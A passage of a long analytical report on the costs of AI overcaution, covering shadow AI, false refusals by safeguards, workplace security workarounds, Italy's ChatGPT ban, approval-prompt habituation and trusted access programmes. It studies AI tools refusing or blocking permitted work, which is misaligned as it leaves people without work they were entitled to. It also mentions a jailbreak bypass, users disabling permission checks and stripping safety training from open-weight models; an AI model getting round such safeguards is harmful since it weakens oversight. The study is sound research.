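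The rise from 20 to 43 per cent may be partly because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year. Some organisations may also have become better at noticing shadow AI, although only 29 per cent reported regular audits for it. IBM says the sample is not statistical and margins of error do not apply.

#### Why the difference is not the cost of shadow AI

Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may differ from others in ways that make breaches more expensive, such as being larger. Suppose a breach costs a large firm $5.5 million and a small one $3.5 million, whether or not staff use shadow AI. If 62 per cent of the high-use group and 28.5 per cent of the low-use group were large, the average costs would be $4.74 million and $4.07 million. These invented figures reproduce the whole $670,000 gap through firm size alone.

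Organisation size probably plays some part. In a survey described in TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, 72 per cent of AI users at organisations with at least 1,500 people admitted using AI they believed was prohibited, compared with 60 per cent at smaller ones. The gap in the example is larger, so size is unlikely to explain all of it.

The 2025 report contains other possible explanations. Organisations with a serious shortage of security staff had breaches that cost $1.57 million more than those with little or no shortage. An overstretched security team may take months to approve a new AI tool, which encourages shadow AI, and may also take longer to contain a breach. IBM examined 30 such factors one at a time, so it did not separate their effects. In that analysis, shadow AI was associated with an extra $200,321 per breach, and the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra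 $193,511. These figures are so close that much of the extra cost might come with using AI at all, approved or not.

A study of breached organisations also cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Suppose that 5 per cent of low-use organisations have a breach in a given year. At IBM's averages, each low-use organisation would lose an expected $203,500:

0.05 × $4.07 million = $203,500

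A high-use organisation's expected loss would be $284,400 if its chance of a breach were 6 per cent and $189,600 if it were 4 per cent. The unapproved tools could therefore be associated with a higher or a lower expected loss, depending on the chance of a breach, which IBM did not measure.

### The reasons people give

People use unapproved tools for many reasons besides overcautious security, so even a reliable estimate of the harm from shadow AI would not measure the harm from overcaution. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues give the most detailed account of those reasons, but they interviewed leaders rather than ordinary staff, so the account is partly managers' guesses about other people's motives.

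| Reason | Evidence | Would fewer false refusals help? |
|---|---|---|
| No approved tool | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues: staff without a tool find their own | No |
| Slow approval or lack of money | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues: planning cycles of four or five years | No |
| Better quality elsewhere | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues: approved tools lacked functions or could not handle the data | Only if a safeguard had weakened the tool |
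| Saving time | Gartner: a frequent reason among staff who have a company tool | Only if refusals caused the delay |
| Habit | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues: staff already used ChatGPT when the policy arrived | Rarely |
| Blocked features | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues: some employers switch off agent functions, with no count of who then left | No, but restoring the features might |
| Refused requests | No figure in any of these studies | Yes |

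None of the published results from these surveys includes a question about refusals. Harmonic Security's *How Many AI Tools Are Employees Using?* claims that staff turn to other tools when the official ones "feel too locked down", but it does not measure how often this happens, and the company sells monitoring software. In the survey in TechRadar's article, about 30 per cent cited restrictive policies or their coworkers' reactions as reasons for keeping their AI use private, not for choosing the tool.

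The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers did ask employees who never use AI at work about approval. Fourteen per cent of this group, or about 4 per cent of all employees, said that AI tools were not approved or allowed. These people may be losing the whole benefit of AI, but estimates of shadow AI exclude them because they follow the rules.

#### Staff who had no tool and staff who left one

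False refusals by an approved AI tool can push workers towards unapproved ones only if they have access to the approved tool. Several of the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) used AI on personal laptops because their employers had banned it completely. They had no approved tool, so a more accurate classifier would not have changed their behaviour.

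Gartner's 88 per cent figure is more relevant here because it covers people who have a company tool, but they may use a second tool without abandoning the first. Gartner also found that people who combine company and personal tools are 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who use only company tools. The personal tools may be better for some tasks, or enthusiasts may simply use all AI tools more. Epoch AI points out that people can also move from personal to company tools, as when frequent users ask their employer to pay for a subscription.

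The number of staff who use personal AI is a poor guide to how much of that use false blocks cause. In the hypothetical company with 500 staff, safeguards produce 22,000 false blocks a year, and workers switch tools after a quarter of them. Some will switch to another approved tool, so at most 5,500 tasks a year move to unapproved ones. Suppose a survey finds that 88 per cent of the staff use personal AI. If each does so for one task every working day, they complete 96,800 tasks a year this way, and false blocks explain at most 6 per cent of them. If each does so for one task every ten working days, the total is 9,680, and false blocks could explain up to 57 per cent.

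### Separating refusals from other causes

General questions about motives invite general answers such as "it saves time", which could describe a faster tool or one that refuses less. Questions about the last occasion would be more useful:

1. What was the last work task for which you used an AI tool that your employer did not provide?
2. Did you have an approved AI tool at the time, and had you used the other tool before you got it?
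3. Did you try the approved tool for this task?
4. If so, did it refuse, give a vague answer, switch to a weaker model, take too long or lack a feature you needed?
5. If not, was it because you expected a refusal, preferred the other tool or used it out of habit?
6. Did your manager know about the other tool and allow it?

The second question separates people who left an approved tool from people who never had one or were already in the habit of using another. The fifth would identify people who stopped asking after earlier refusals. Workers may misjudge their own motives, and a refusal is a more respectable reason to give than a preference for another tool, so an employer should compare the answers with its logs where it can.

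Some workers will also hide unapproved use, even in an anonymous survey. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus "I have used an unapproved AI tool for work". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 per cent have used an unapproved tool, but nobody has revealed their own answer. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

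An employer can also measure how often a worker's device connects to an outside AI service within, say, ten minutes after the approved tool wrongly blocks that worker's request. As with abandoned tasks, it should then subtract the rate of such connections after similar requests that the tool answered.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's AI tool wrongly blocks 1,800 requests a month, and that employees switch to an outside tool after 15 per cent of those blocks but also after 6 per cent of similar requests that were answered. The false blocks then account for the difference of 9 percentage points, or about 162 extra switches. If the logs show 9,000 visits to outside AI services that month, false blocks directly account for less than 2 per cent of them.

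If outside use was already unusually high in the ten minutes before a block, the worker was probably using both tools on a difficult task, and the block may not have caused the later visit. A sudden change in a safeguard can also help test whether blocks cause outside use. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, for example, outside use should have fallen among laboratory staff whose requests the classifier had wrongly blocked, but not among accountants at the same company.

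Matching by the minute would miss someone who has one bad week with the approved tool and then uses other tools for everything. The employer could detect such lasting effects by following workers for several months after a first refusal and comparing them with colleagues who made similar requests and got answers. This comparison would need many workers.

The largest gap is AI use on personal phones, which company logs do not cover. Several leaders in the Australian interviews expected blocking to push use onto personal devices. An approved tool could partly fill this gap by showing one optional question after a refusal, "What will you do now?", with answers such as rephrase, ask a colleague, use another tool or give up. Some workers would ignore the question or give a safe answer, but those who responded would not have to remember later what they did after the refusal.

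## Field studies of workers under security rules and bans

Researchers who studied passwords, encryption and file restrictions before AI assistants existed asked workers what got in their way, which surveys of shadow AI rarely do. In 2023, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT let economists observe how software developers across the country coped without it. Little of this evidence concerns refusals, so its value here depends on how closely a refusal resembles a password rule, a ban or a warning.

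### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the actual or expected burden of a rule against the benefit to themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that each person has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into security. Once people reach that limit, they stop following some of the rules.

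All security rules draw on the same budget of employee effort, so a new rule can reduce compliance with an existing one. Suppose an employee will put up with 15 minutes of security effort a day and already spends 13 on logins and encrypting files (all figures are invented). An AI filter that adds five minutes of rewording raises the total to 18, and the employee may stop encrypting files. An evaluation of the filter alone would miss this. According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden users perceive matters more than the burden one could measure. A short interruption that seems pointless might therefore use up more of the budget than a longer one that makes sense.

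Seventeen interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how large the budget is or how much it varies. The theory is also hard to refute, because a researcher can explain any broken rule by saying that the worker had run out of budget. A company could test it by adding a burden for a randomly chosen half of its staff and checking whether they follow an unrelated rule less often than the other half.

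### Herley's sum

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Let H be the harm to each victim of an attack, and Δp the amount by which a piece of advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim. The advice is worth following only if:

yearly cost per user < Δp × H

Herley applied this to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing in their passwords. About 0.37 per cent of users fell victim each year, and Herley assumed each victim lost 10 hours sorting it out, an average of 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Someone who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much, even if the checks stopped every attack. For 180 million American adults at twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost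 $15.9 billion a year. The time victims lost was worth $96 million, and direct phishing losses were about $60 million, most of which banks refunded.

The paper also covers false positives among the certificate warnings that browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity. Herley could not find any user whom such a warning had saved from harm. Most fraudulent sites had no certificates, so they triggered no warning, while legitimate sites triggered many by letting their certificates expire.

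The estimates are rough, but the phishing result would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten. A more serious objection is that the calculation takes the current level of attacks as given. Fraudsters avoided certificates partly because a faulty one would trigger the warning, so the warnings may have prevented attacks that never appeared in the figures. Herley accepted that certificates were still necessary and that much security advice is beneficial. He wanted security experts to drop outdated advice and rank the rest by importance.

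An employer pays for both the lost time and any breach, so it can compare the two costs for its own safeguards. The hypothetical company with 500 staff loses about $194,000 a year to false blocks. If the company's own data filter caused all of those blocks, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a breach by 3.9 percentage points to pay for itself, assuming a breach costs $4.99 million, IBM's latest average.

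The tradeoff for users is different with a vendor's safeguards against misuse, because these mainly protect other people. A chemist gains almost nothing from a classifier that stops someone else from making a weapon. By Herley's reasoning, the chemist has no selfish reason to tolerate false blocks, even if the classifier does society much more good than harm.

### Shadow security

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) describes employees who found official security rules unworkable and replaced them with protections of their own. One had no encrypted memory stick, so they copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Another carried two laptops because the locked one could not run all the necessary software.

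The study draws on interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of one multinational company, in the United States and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 took active steps to protect it. Many had nevertheless run into obstacles:

| What employees reported | Number (of 118) |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| They used unofficial practices in response to such blocks | 43 |
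| Following the rules slowed down their work | 47 |
| Slow IT support led them to find their own solution | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for rarely used systems | 37 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 |

The first two rows are this research's closest measure of what people do after a block. If the 43 employees who had found a way round a block were all among the 53 who had been blocked, about four in five blocked employees had done so at least once. The share of blocks they got round could be much lower. One workaround was to ask the sender of a blocked document to change its file extension so that the filter would let it through, much as AI users reword a refused request.

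The employees volunteered through the company newsletter, with encouragement from the head of security, and received about $40 each. Recruiting them this way may have attracted people interested in security, which would help explain the 108. The interviewers did not encourage anyone to confess to breaking rules, so the numbers in the table are probably too low. The researchers later found more such practices at a different organisation. They did not measure how much time employees lost to the obstacles or whether any workaround led to a breach.

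Kirlappos and colleagues do not claim that the security measures employees devise themselves are good enough. Employees can easily overestimate the protection these provide, as the employee who deleted files from an ordinary memory stick probably did. Practices also differ between teams, because staff learn them from managers and colleagues. None of the three managers in the study had received any security training. A team leader who recommends a personal AI account could similarly make its use a habit across the team.

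The researchers advise security departments to treat workarounds as evidence of where the rules fail, and not to take silence as approval. Eight employees said the company had ignored the concerns they reported, which gives people little reason to report others. If an employer gets no complaints about its AI filter, the filter may be good, or staff may have found a way around it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

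Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and users regained access on 28 April. The ban gave researchers a chance to measure how much work people lose, which interviews can't show. Because it was sudden and affected one country, they could compare developers in Italy with developers in neighbouring countries. They subtracted the change in output elsewhere from the change in Italy, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

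Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using public records of 8,193 users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, from an average of 2.4 per cent. Over the next three working days, there was no clear difference from users in the comparison countries.

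The paper's summary calls this a fall in output of around 50 per cent, which is too strong. Releases are rare, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 10 per cent to one of about 90 per cent. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, did not clearly fall, and developers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect on any measure.

Italians quickly looked for ways round the ban. Google searches about VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week, on a scale where 100 is the highest level in the period. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, has some unlisted entry points, called bridges, that are harder to block. The number of Italians using bridges rose by about 9 per cent, while use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest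 that developers lost output because they spent time getting round the ban, and recovered once they succeeded. The timing is consistent with this, but the search and Tor figures cover the whole population and do not show what any developer did.

#### Why the later studies disagree

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the pair's first paper. It was larger, used different measures and reached a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then covered the whole ban, and its findings differed from those of both earlier papers.

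| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the ban | First five working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Any release that day | Any productive action that day | Number of contributions that week |
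| Overall effect | Fewer releases for two days, in one group | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | No clear change | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |

In the 2024 paper, developers whose accounts dated from 2017 or later were more productive without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but resolved fewer reported problems. The newer developers may have gained because ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023 and beginners could not tell. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions contained errors, and users overlooked these 39 per cent of the time. They also mention that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Models have improved so much since then that neither the gain nor its cause can be assumed to hold today.

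Bonabi and colleagues object that four days are too short to see the effect on software projects, which take weeks. But they also found a fall of 7.9 per cent in the first week alone, when the 2024 paper found no overall change, so the length of the study cannot fully explain the difference. The studies also use different measures, so a developer who works on the same number of days but makes fewer changes on each would show a fall in one study and no change in the other. "Less experienced" meant the newer half of accounts in the 2024 paper and the newest quarter in *Beyond Code*. This may explain part of the disagreement about beginners, but probably not why one study found a gain and the other a loss of 15 per cent.

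The papers also differ on which other AI tools developers could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible in Italy, while Bonabi and colleagues state that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported and those it did not, which suggests that few developers switched to it.

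The researchers checked whether VPNs had distorted their result by looking at the first week separately, assuming that few people would have started using one by then. That assumption is doubtful because VPN searches jumped on the first working day. However, developers who got round the ban would make its effect look smaller, so the true loss from having no access may exceed 6.4 per cent.

*Beyond Code* gives the best estimate for a ban lasting weeks, because it covers the most people and the whole period. Its margin of error covers falls in output of about 2 to 10 per cent. The average includes developers who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third of the developers had used it (an invented share), those users would have lost about 19 per cent of their output. Output was close to normal in the third week but about 7 per cent down in the fourth, and the newest developers had not fully recovered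 four weeks after the ban ended.

A ban removes the tool for every task, but false refusals affect only some tasks, so the productivity losses from the two are not comparable. In the worked example, the average worker loses about 0.4 per cent of the working day to false refusals. Even a study of 88,022 people could not have detected a loss that small.

### Approval prompts and habituation

People stop reading a warning they see often, an effect called habituation. Herley cites Sunshine and colleagues, who surveyed over 400 web users and found that most ignored certificate warnings because they had seen so many false alarms. People can become habituated to approval prompts in the same way.

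In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to measure how often people reject dangerous commands. The testers used Claude Code on a project set up for the study and did not know what was being measured. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

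The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with habituation, but testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the failure had some other cause. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared because nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic also does not report whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random. If the timing was not random, some of the fall could reflect differences between people who reached 50 prompts and people who did not.

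Behaviour outside the laboratory is consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits before starting a task, so they evidently read some requests. A plan appears once and involves decisions they care about, while a prompt to run a routine command may appear a hundred times a day. A high approval rate alone would not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

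Many users also turn off permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically. Nearly all of these users had a rule so broad that it let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Some users built their own substitute for approval prompts. Vorwerck describes an engineer called Kai, whose colleagues hated the prompts but whose company considered skipping them too dangerous. Kai wrote a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person for review, and dropped it when Anthropic released its automated check. This is close to shadow security, except that Kai seems to have taken the company's concerns into account from the start.

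#### What happened when prompts were cut

Anthropic tested its automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that the check allowed. Both missed the remaining 110. In this experiment, replacing the testers with the check removed nearly all of the interruptions and blocked most of the dangerous commands.

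The evidence from real work is weaker. Among business customers, people who used the automated check completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but they had chosen to use it, and keen users of AI would probably have produced more anyway.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. The comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so if the systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates, the difference in overall risk could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

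All of these figures come from the company that sells the tool, but the experiment is convincing evidence that a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection. Automated checks carry a different type of risk. Different people overlook different commands, while an attacker who finds a gap in an automated check can use it against every customer until the vendor closes it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for important changes to live systems.

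### How a refusal differs from a rule or a prompt

The older findings apply most directly to safeguards that work like older security measures. An employer's filter for confidential data resembles the file restrictions that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, because staff know roughly what it forbids and the company benefits from it. A vendor's classifier is less similar because workers seldom know its rules, cannot ask the IT department for an exception, and may find that it blocks a request it allowed the day before.

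This unpredictability could lead more people to stop asking. An employee can plan for a password change that takes three minutes, but not for a refusal that may or may not come. In the interviews behind the compliance budget, expected burdens influenced people as well as actual ones, but nobody has measured this effect for AI refusals.

Habituation also works differently, since a user cannot click through a refusal. The closer parallel is a fallback notice, which tells the user that the tool has switched to a weaker model. A worker who sees one every day may stop noticing it, and then won't realize the model has changed. Anthropic's experiment suggests this could happen within a single long session, though it tested prompts that required an answer, and people may overlook a passive notice even sooner.

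Unlike a password rule, a refusal sometimes disappears when the user asks again. This softens the loss but creates a gamble. Suppose that each retry takes 3 minutes and a successful one saves 30, as in the earlier worked example. A retry is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Suppose also that half of all refusals are random, so that each retry has an even chance of working, and the other half are fixed and never yield (both invented). The worker cannot tell which kind this one is, but each failure makes a fixed block more likely:

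| Retries that have failed | Chance that the next one works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 6% |

A sensible worker would try at least twice before giving up. When rewording can't lift the block, this wastes six minutes, so someone who meets ten such blocks a day loses an hour. A vendor could prevent much of this by stating in the refusal whether rewording is likely to help. A penetration tester who learned at once that the block was deliberate could go straight to another method. Attackers would learn little from the notice about the categories that Anthropic already publishes, but for blocks near the boundary they could learn which requests are worth rewording.

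## When extra caution makes an organisation less secure

The costs measured so far are mostly lost time and weaker work, but a false block can also cause a security problem. The blocked worker may paste the same document into a personal chatbot account, or a security team may leave a flaw open for another day. A stricter safeguard makes an organisation less secure when the harm from this displaced and delayed work exceeds the harm that the extra strictness prevents:

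(B × m × r × L) + D > P × L

The terms compare a year under the stricter setting with a year under a looser one, or under no safeguard at all:

- B is the number of extra harmless tasks that the stricter setting blocks.
- m is the share of those tasks that workers move to an unapproved tool.
- r is the share of the moved tasks that leak data there.
- L is the average damage from a leak, which the formula treats as the same everywhere.
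- D is the damage that occurs because blocks delayed security work.
- P is the number of extra leaks that the stricter setting prevents.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's staff give an AI tool 1,000,000 tasks a year, and 1,000 of these would leak data (all figures here are invented). The company's filter stops 800 of the 1,000. It also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the other 999,000, or about 20,000 tasks. Workers move a quarter of those to unapproved tools, where 5 per cent leak. The filter prevents 800 leaks and causes about 250, so it still helps. Leaving delays aside, it would stop helping if workers moved 80 per cent of the blocked tasks, because 20,000 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 800.

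The result depends heavily on the leak rate in the unapproved tools:

| Leak rate in unapproved tools | New leaks if a quarter of blocked tasks move | Share that must move before the filter stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | Never reached |
| 5% | 250 | 80% |
| 10% | 500 | 40% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20% |

The leak rate depends on where the work goes. Hugging Face moved its blocked analysis to a model on its own machines, so the data never left the company. A personal chatbot account sends the data to a provider that may have no contract with the employer. Running a model locally carries other risks. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors but opposes a general ban on them, because a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help.

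The calculation above overstates the filter's benefit because it assumes that the 800 leaks the filter stops never happen elsewhere. A worker blocked from summarising a confidential customer list still needs the summary and may get it another way. If workers also move a quarter of these tasks, 200 of the 800 leaks happen anyway. The filter then prevents 600 leaks and causes 250, a net gain of 350. The break-even share, m, falls from 80 per cent to 44 per cent, where 800 × (1 − m) equals 1,000 × m.

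A filter can prevent more leaks than it causes and still be too strict. Suppose a looser setting would stop 700 leaks instead of 800 but wrongly block only 5,000 tasks. If a quarter of blocked tasks again moved outside the approved tool, the looser setting would prevent 525 leaks and cause about 63, for a net gain of 462. Although the stricter setting stops 100 more leaks inside the approved tool, it leaves the company with about 110 more overall. An employer would miss this if it compared the strict filter only with no filter.

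#### Delayed defensive work

Delays can matter more than leaks even if they affect few tasks. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 false blocks hit repairs to security flaws, for example because a log contains passwords. If attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting each open flaw on any given day, and a break-in does as much damage as 1,000 leaks, each day of average delay costs the equivalent of 200 leaks:

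200 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 200

Only 1 per cent of the false blocks involved security repairs, but an average delay of 1.75 days to those repairs would cancel the strict filter's net gain of 350. The company could avoid most of this damage by exempting the few people who do the repairs from the filter.

#### Which inputs have evidence behind them

Only block rates have been measured well in real use, and even those figures often combine correct and mistaken blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, for example, reports blocks in less than 5 per cent of sessions, a figure that includes both kinds. An employer can estimate P by running its filter in simulation mode and having someone check the matches.

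Nobody has measured what share of blocked tasks workers move elsewhere, or how often doing so leaks data. Surveys suggest that between a third and three-fifths of workers have used AI in ways their employer had not approved, but they don't show how much of this use followed a block. Evidence on delay comes from single cases. Cisco Talos states that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but doesn't say by how long.

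The available evidence therefore cannot show whether overcaution makes a typical organisation less secure. A particular employer could find out by measuring how many leaks the filter prevents, how many it causes by pushing blocked tasks elsewhere, and whether it delays security repairs. In the example, if a tenth of blocked tasks move and 20 per cent of those leak, the filter prevents 720 leaks and causes 400. That is a net reduction of 320 leaks, though delayed security repairs could offset it.

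### The asymmetry argument

Many defenders face high refusal rates on leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Cisco Talos argued in August that these refusals give attackers an advantage. Each refusal sends a defender back to manual work, while an attacker can choose a model that rarely refuses, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or strip the safety training out of an open-weight model. Until recently, the best hosted models reasoned well enough, compared with the alternatives, for defenders to tolerate the refusals. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of that gap while the newest hosted models have become stricter, so defenders now accept more restrictions for a smaller improvement in reasoning.

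AI companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It also admitted that restrictions had hindered people working in good faith, because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a developer or a thief.

#### Are unrestricted models weaker?

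An attacker who avoids refusals by using a weaker model gives up some capability, but for routine work the loss seems to be close to zero. When Anthropic investigated the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same software flaws. Every model in the test could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model. Blocking such work therefore slows defenders and barely hinders attackers.

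Among frontier AI models, a delay of a few months can matter. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. An attacker one generation behind would fail noticeably more often on such tasks. However, the comparison includes no open-weight model, so it does not show how far behind attackers are.

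Defenders can use open-weight models too. A security team that already has one running can match an attacker who uses the same model. If another model refuses its request, the team only has to switch and lose whatever advantage the better model would have given. Teams without the hardware or skills to do this are at a much greater disadvantage, and Talos thinks most teams are in this position.

#### Do safeguards raise attackers' costs?

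Anthropic replies that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks expensive and laborious. This is probably true, but an attacker will not spend more on a jailbreak than the better model is worth. To use invented figures, if a jailbreak takes $50,000 of effort and switching to an unrestricted model adds $5,000 to the cost of an attack, the classifier costs the attacker at most $5,000. The reply's strength therefore depends on how much weaker the unrestricted models are.

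Cisco Talos reports that after AI companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models on their own machines, and it treats this as a sign that restrictions fail. The move could equally be a sign that restrictions partly work. The groups had chosen the hosted models, so they presumably lost something by moving, if only the time spent setting up a replacement.

#### Who benefits and who pays

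The inequality at the start of this section fits an employer's own data filter because the same organisation bears all the harm on both sides of the inequality. A vendor's safeguard against misuse mostly protects other people, so P is close to zero for the employer, and almost any work the safeguard displaces or delays makes the organisation less secure.

Suppose a classifier delays security work at 10,000 customers, at a cost of $20,000 each, and prevents $500 million of damage spread evenly over a million organisations (all figures are invented). The customers lose $200 million in total, so society gains $300 million. But each customer loses $20,000 and gets only $500 of protection. Each is therefore right that the classifier makes it less secure, even though the vendor is also right that the classifier does more good than harm.

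The asymmetry argument is stronger against blocks on work that freely available models already do well than against blocks on skills that only the newest models have. Refusals can also help defenders. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* points out that a guardrail's reaction can reveal a weakness for them to fix.

### The June 2026 suspension

A developer that is too lenient can also disrupt its customers' work, as happened when they lost access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The export controls that followed Amazon's report barred only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, but Anthropic had to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

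*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told companies to consider whether they needed their own controls on the nationality of AI users. Such controls would add another condition for access and could cause more false blocks. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce", so employers can't assume that access won't be suspended again.

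As a rough estimate, if each of the 500 staff in the earlier worked example lost 10 minutes a day (an invented figure) by using an older model, the company would have lost 1,000 hours over the 12 full working days of the suspension, nearly a third of the 3,200 hours it loses to false blocks in a year. Some extra friction is worth accepting if it prevents one such suspension every few years.

The bypass itself seems to have done little or no damage. Anthropic afterwards proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easily others can find them. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first because weaker models could do the same. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according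 to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The suspension therefore shows that officials losing confidence in a safeguard can cause serious disruption, even if the safeguard has let nothing dangerous through.

The suspension was also an extreme case of caution. It blocked all work on the two models, including work by the vetted defenders who had received Mythos 5 from Anthropic to secure important software. Some US organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, but other partners waited longer. Nobody has published an estimate of how much defensive work the suspension delayed.

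### Trusted access programmes

Trusted access programmes are the main remedy vendors offer specialists, but they can help only with the vendor's safeguards, not an employer's filter. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak, with two tiers named Blue and Red.

| Programme or tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
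|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |
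| Anthropic, life sciences | Professional research and development | Life science researchers | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individual adults | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | None stated |

#### Who qualifies

Most security teams should be able to qualify for the defensive tiers, but the offensive tiers require much more evidence. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a company's own testing team for evidence of its skills and proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates and a recent client document. Freelance penetration testers cannot apply, however experienced they are.

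A consultancy also needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. This affects small businesses that outsource their security, because their consultant has to pass two reviews before using the less restricted model on their systems. An October version of the programme's terms adds that Anthropic is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates.

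Access for biologists is newer and harder to assess. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme together with the US government, and by November researchers could apply. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial research.

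In the earlier example of a company with 1,800 false blocks a month, ten security analysts had 900 of them and ten laboratory staff had 540. The Cyber Verification Program changes only cybersecurity safeguards, so it could remove at most the analysts' 900. The laboratory would have to apply separately to the life sciences programme.

#### Waiting and setting up

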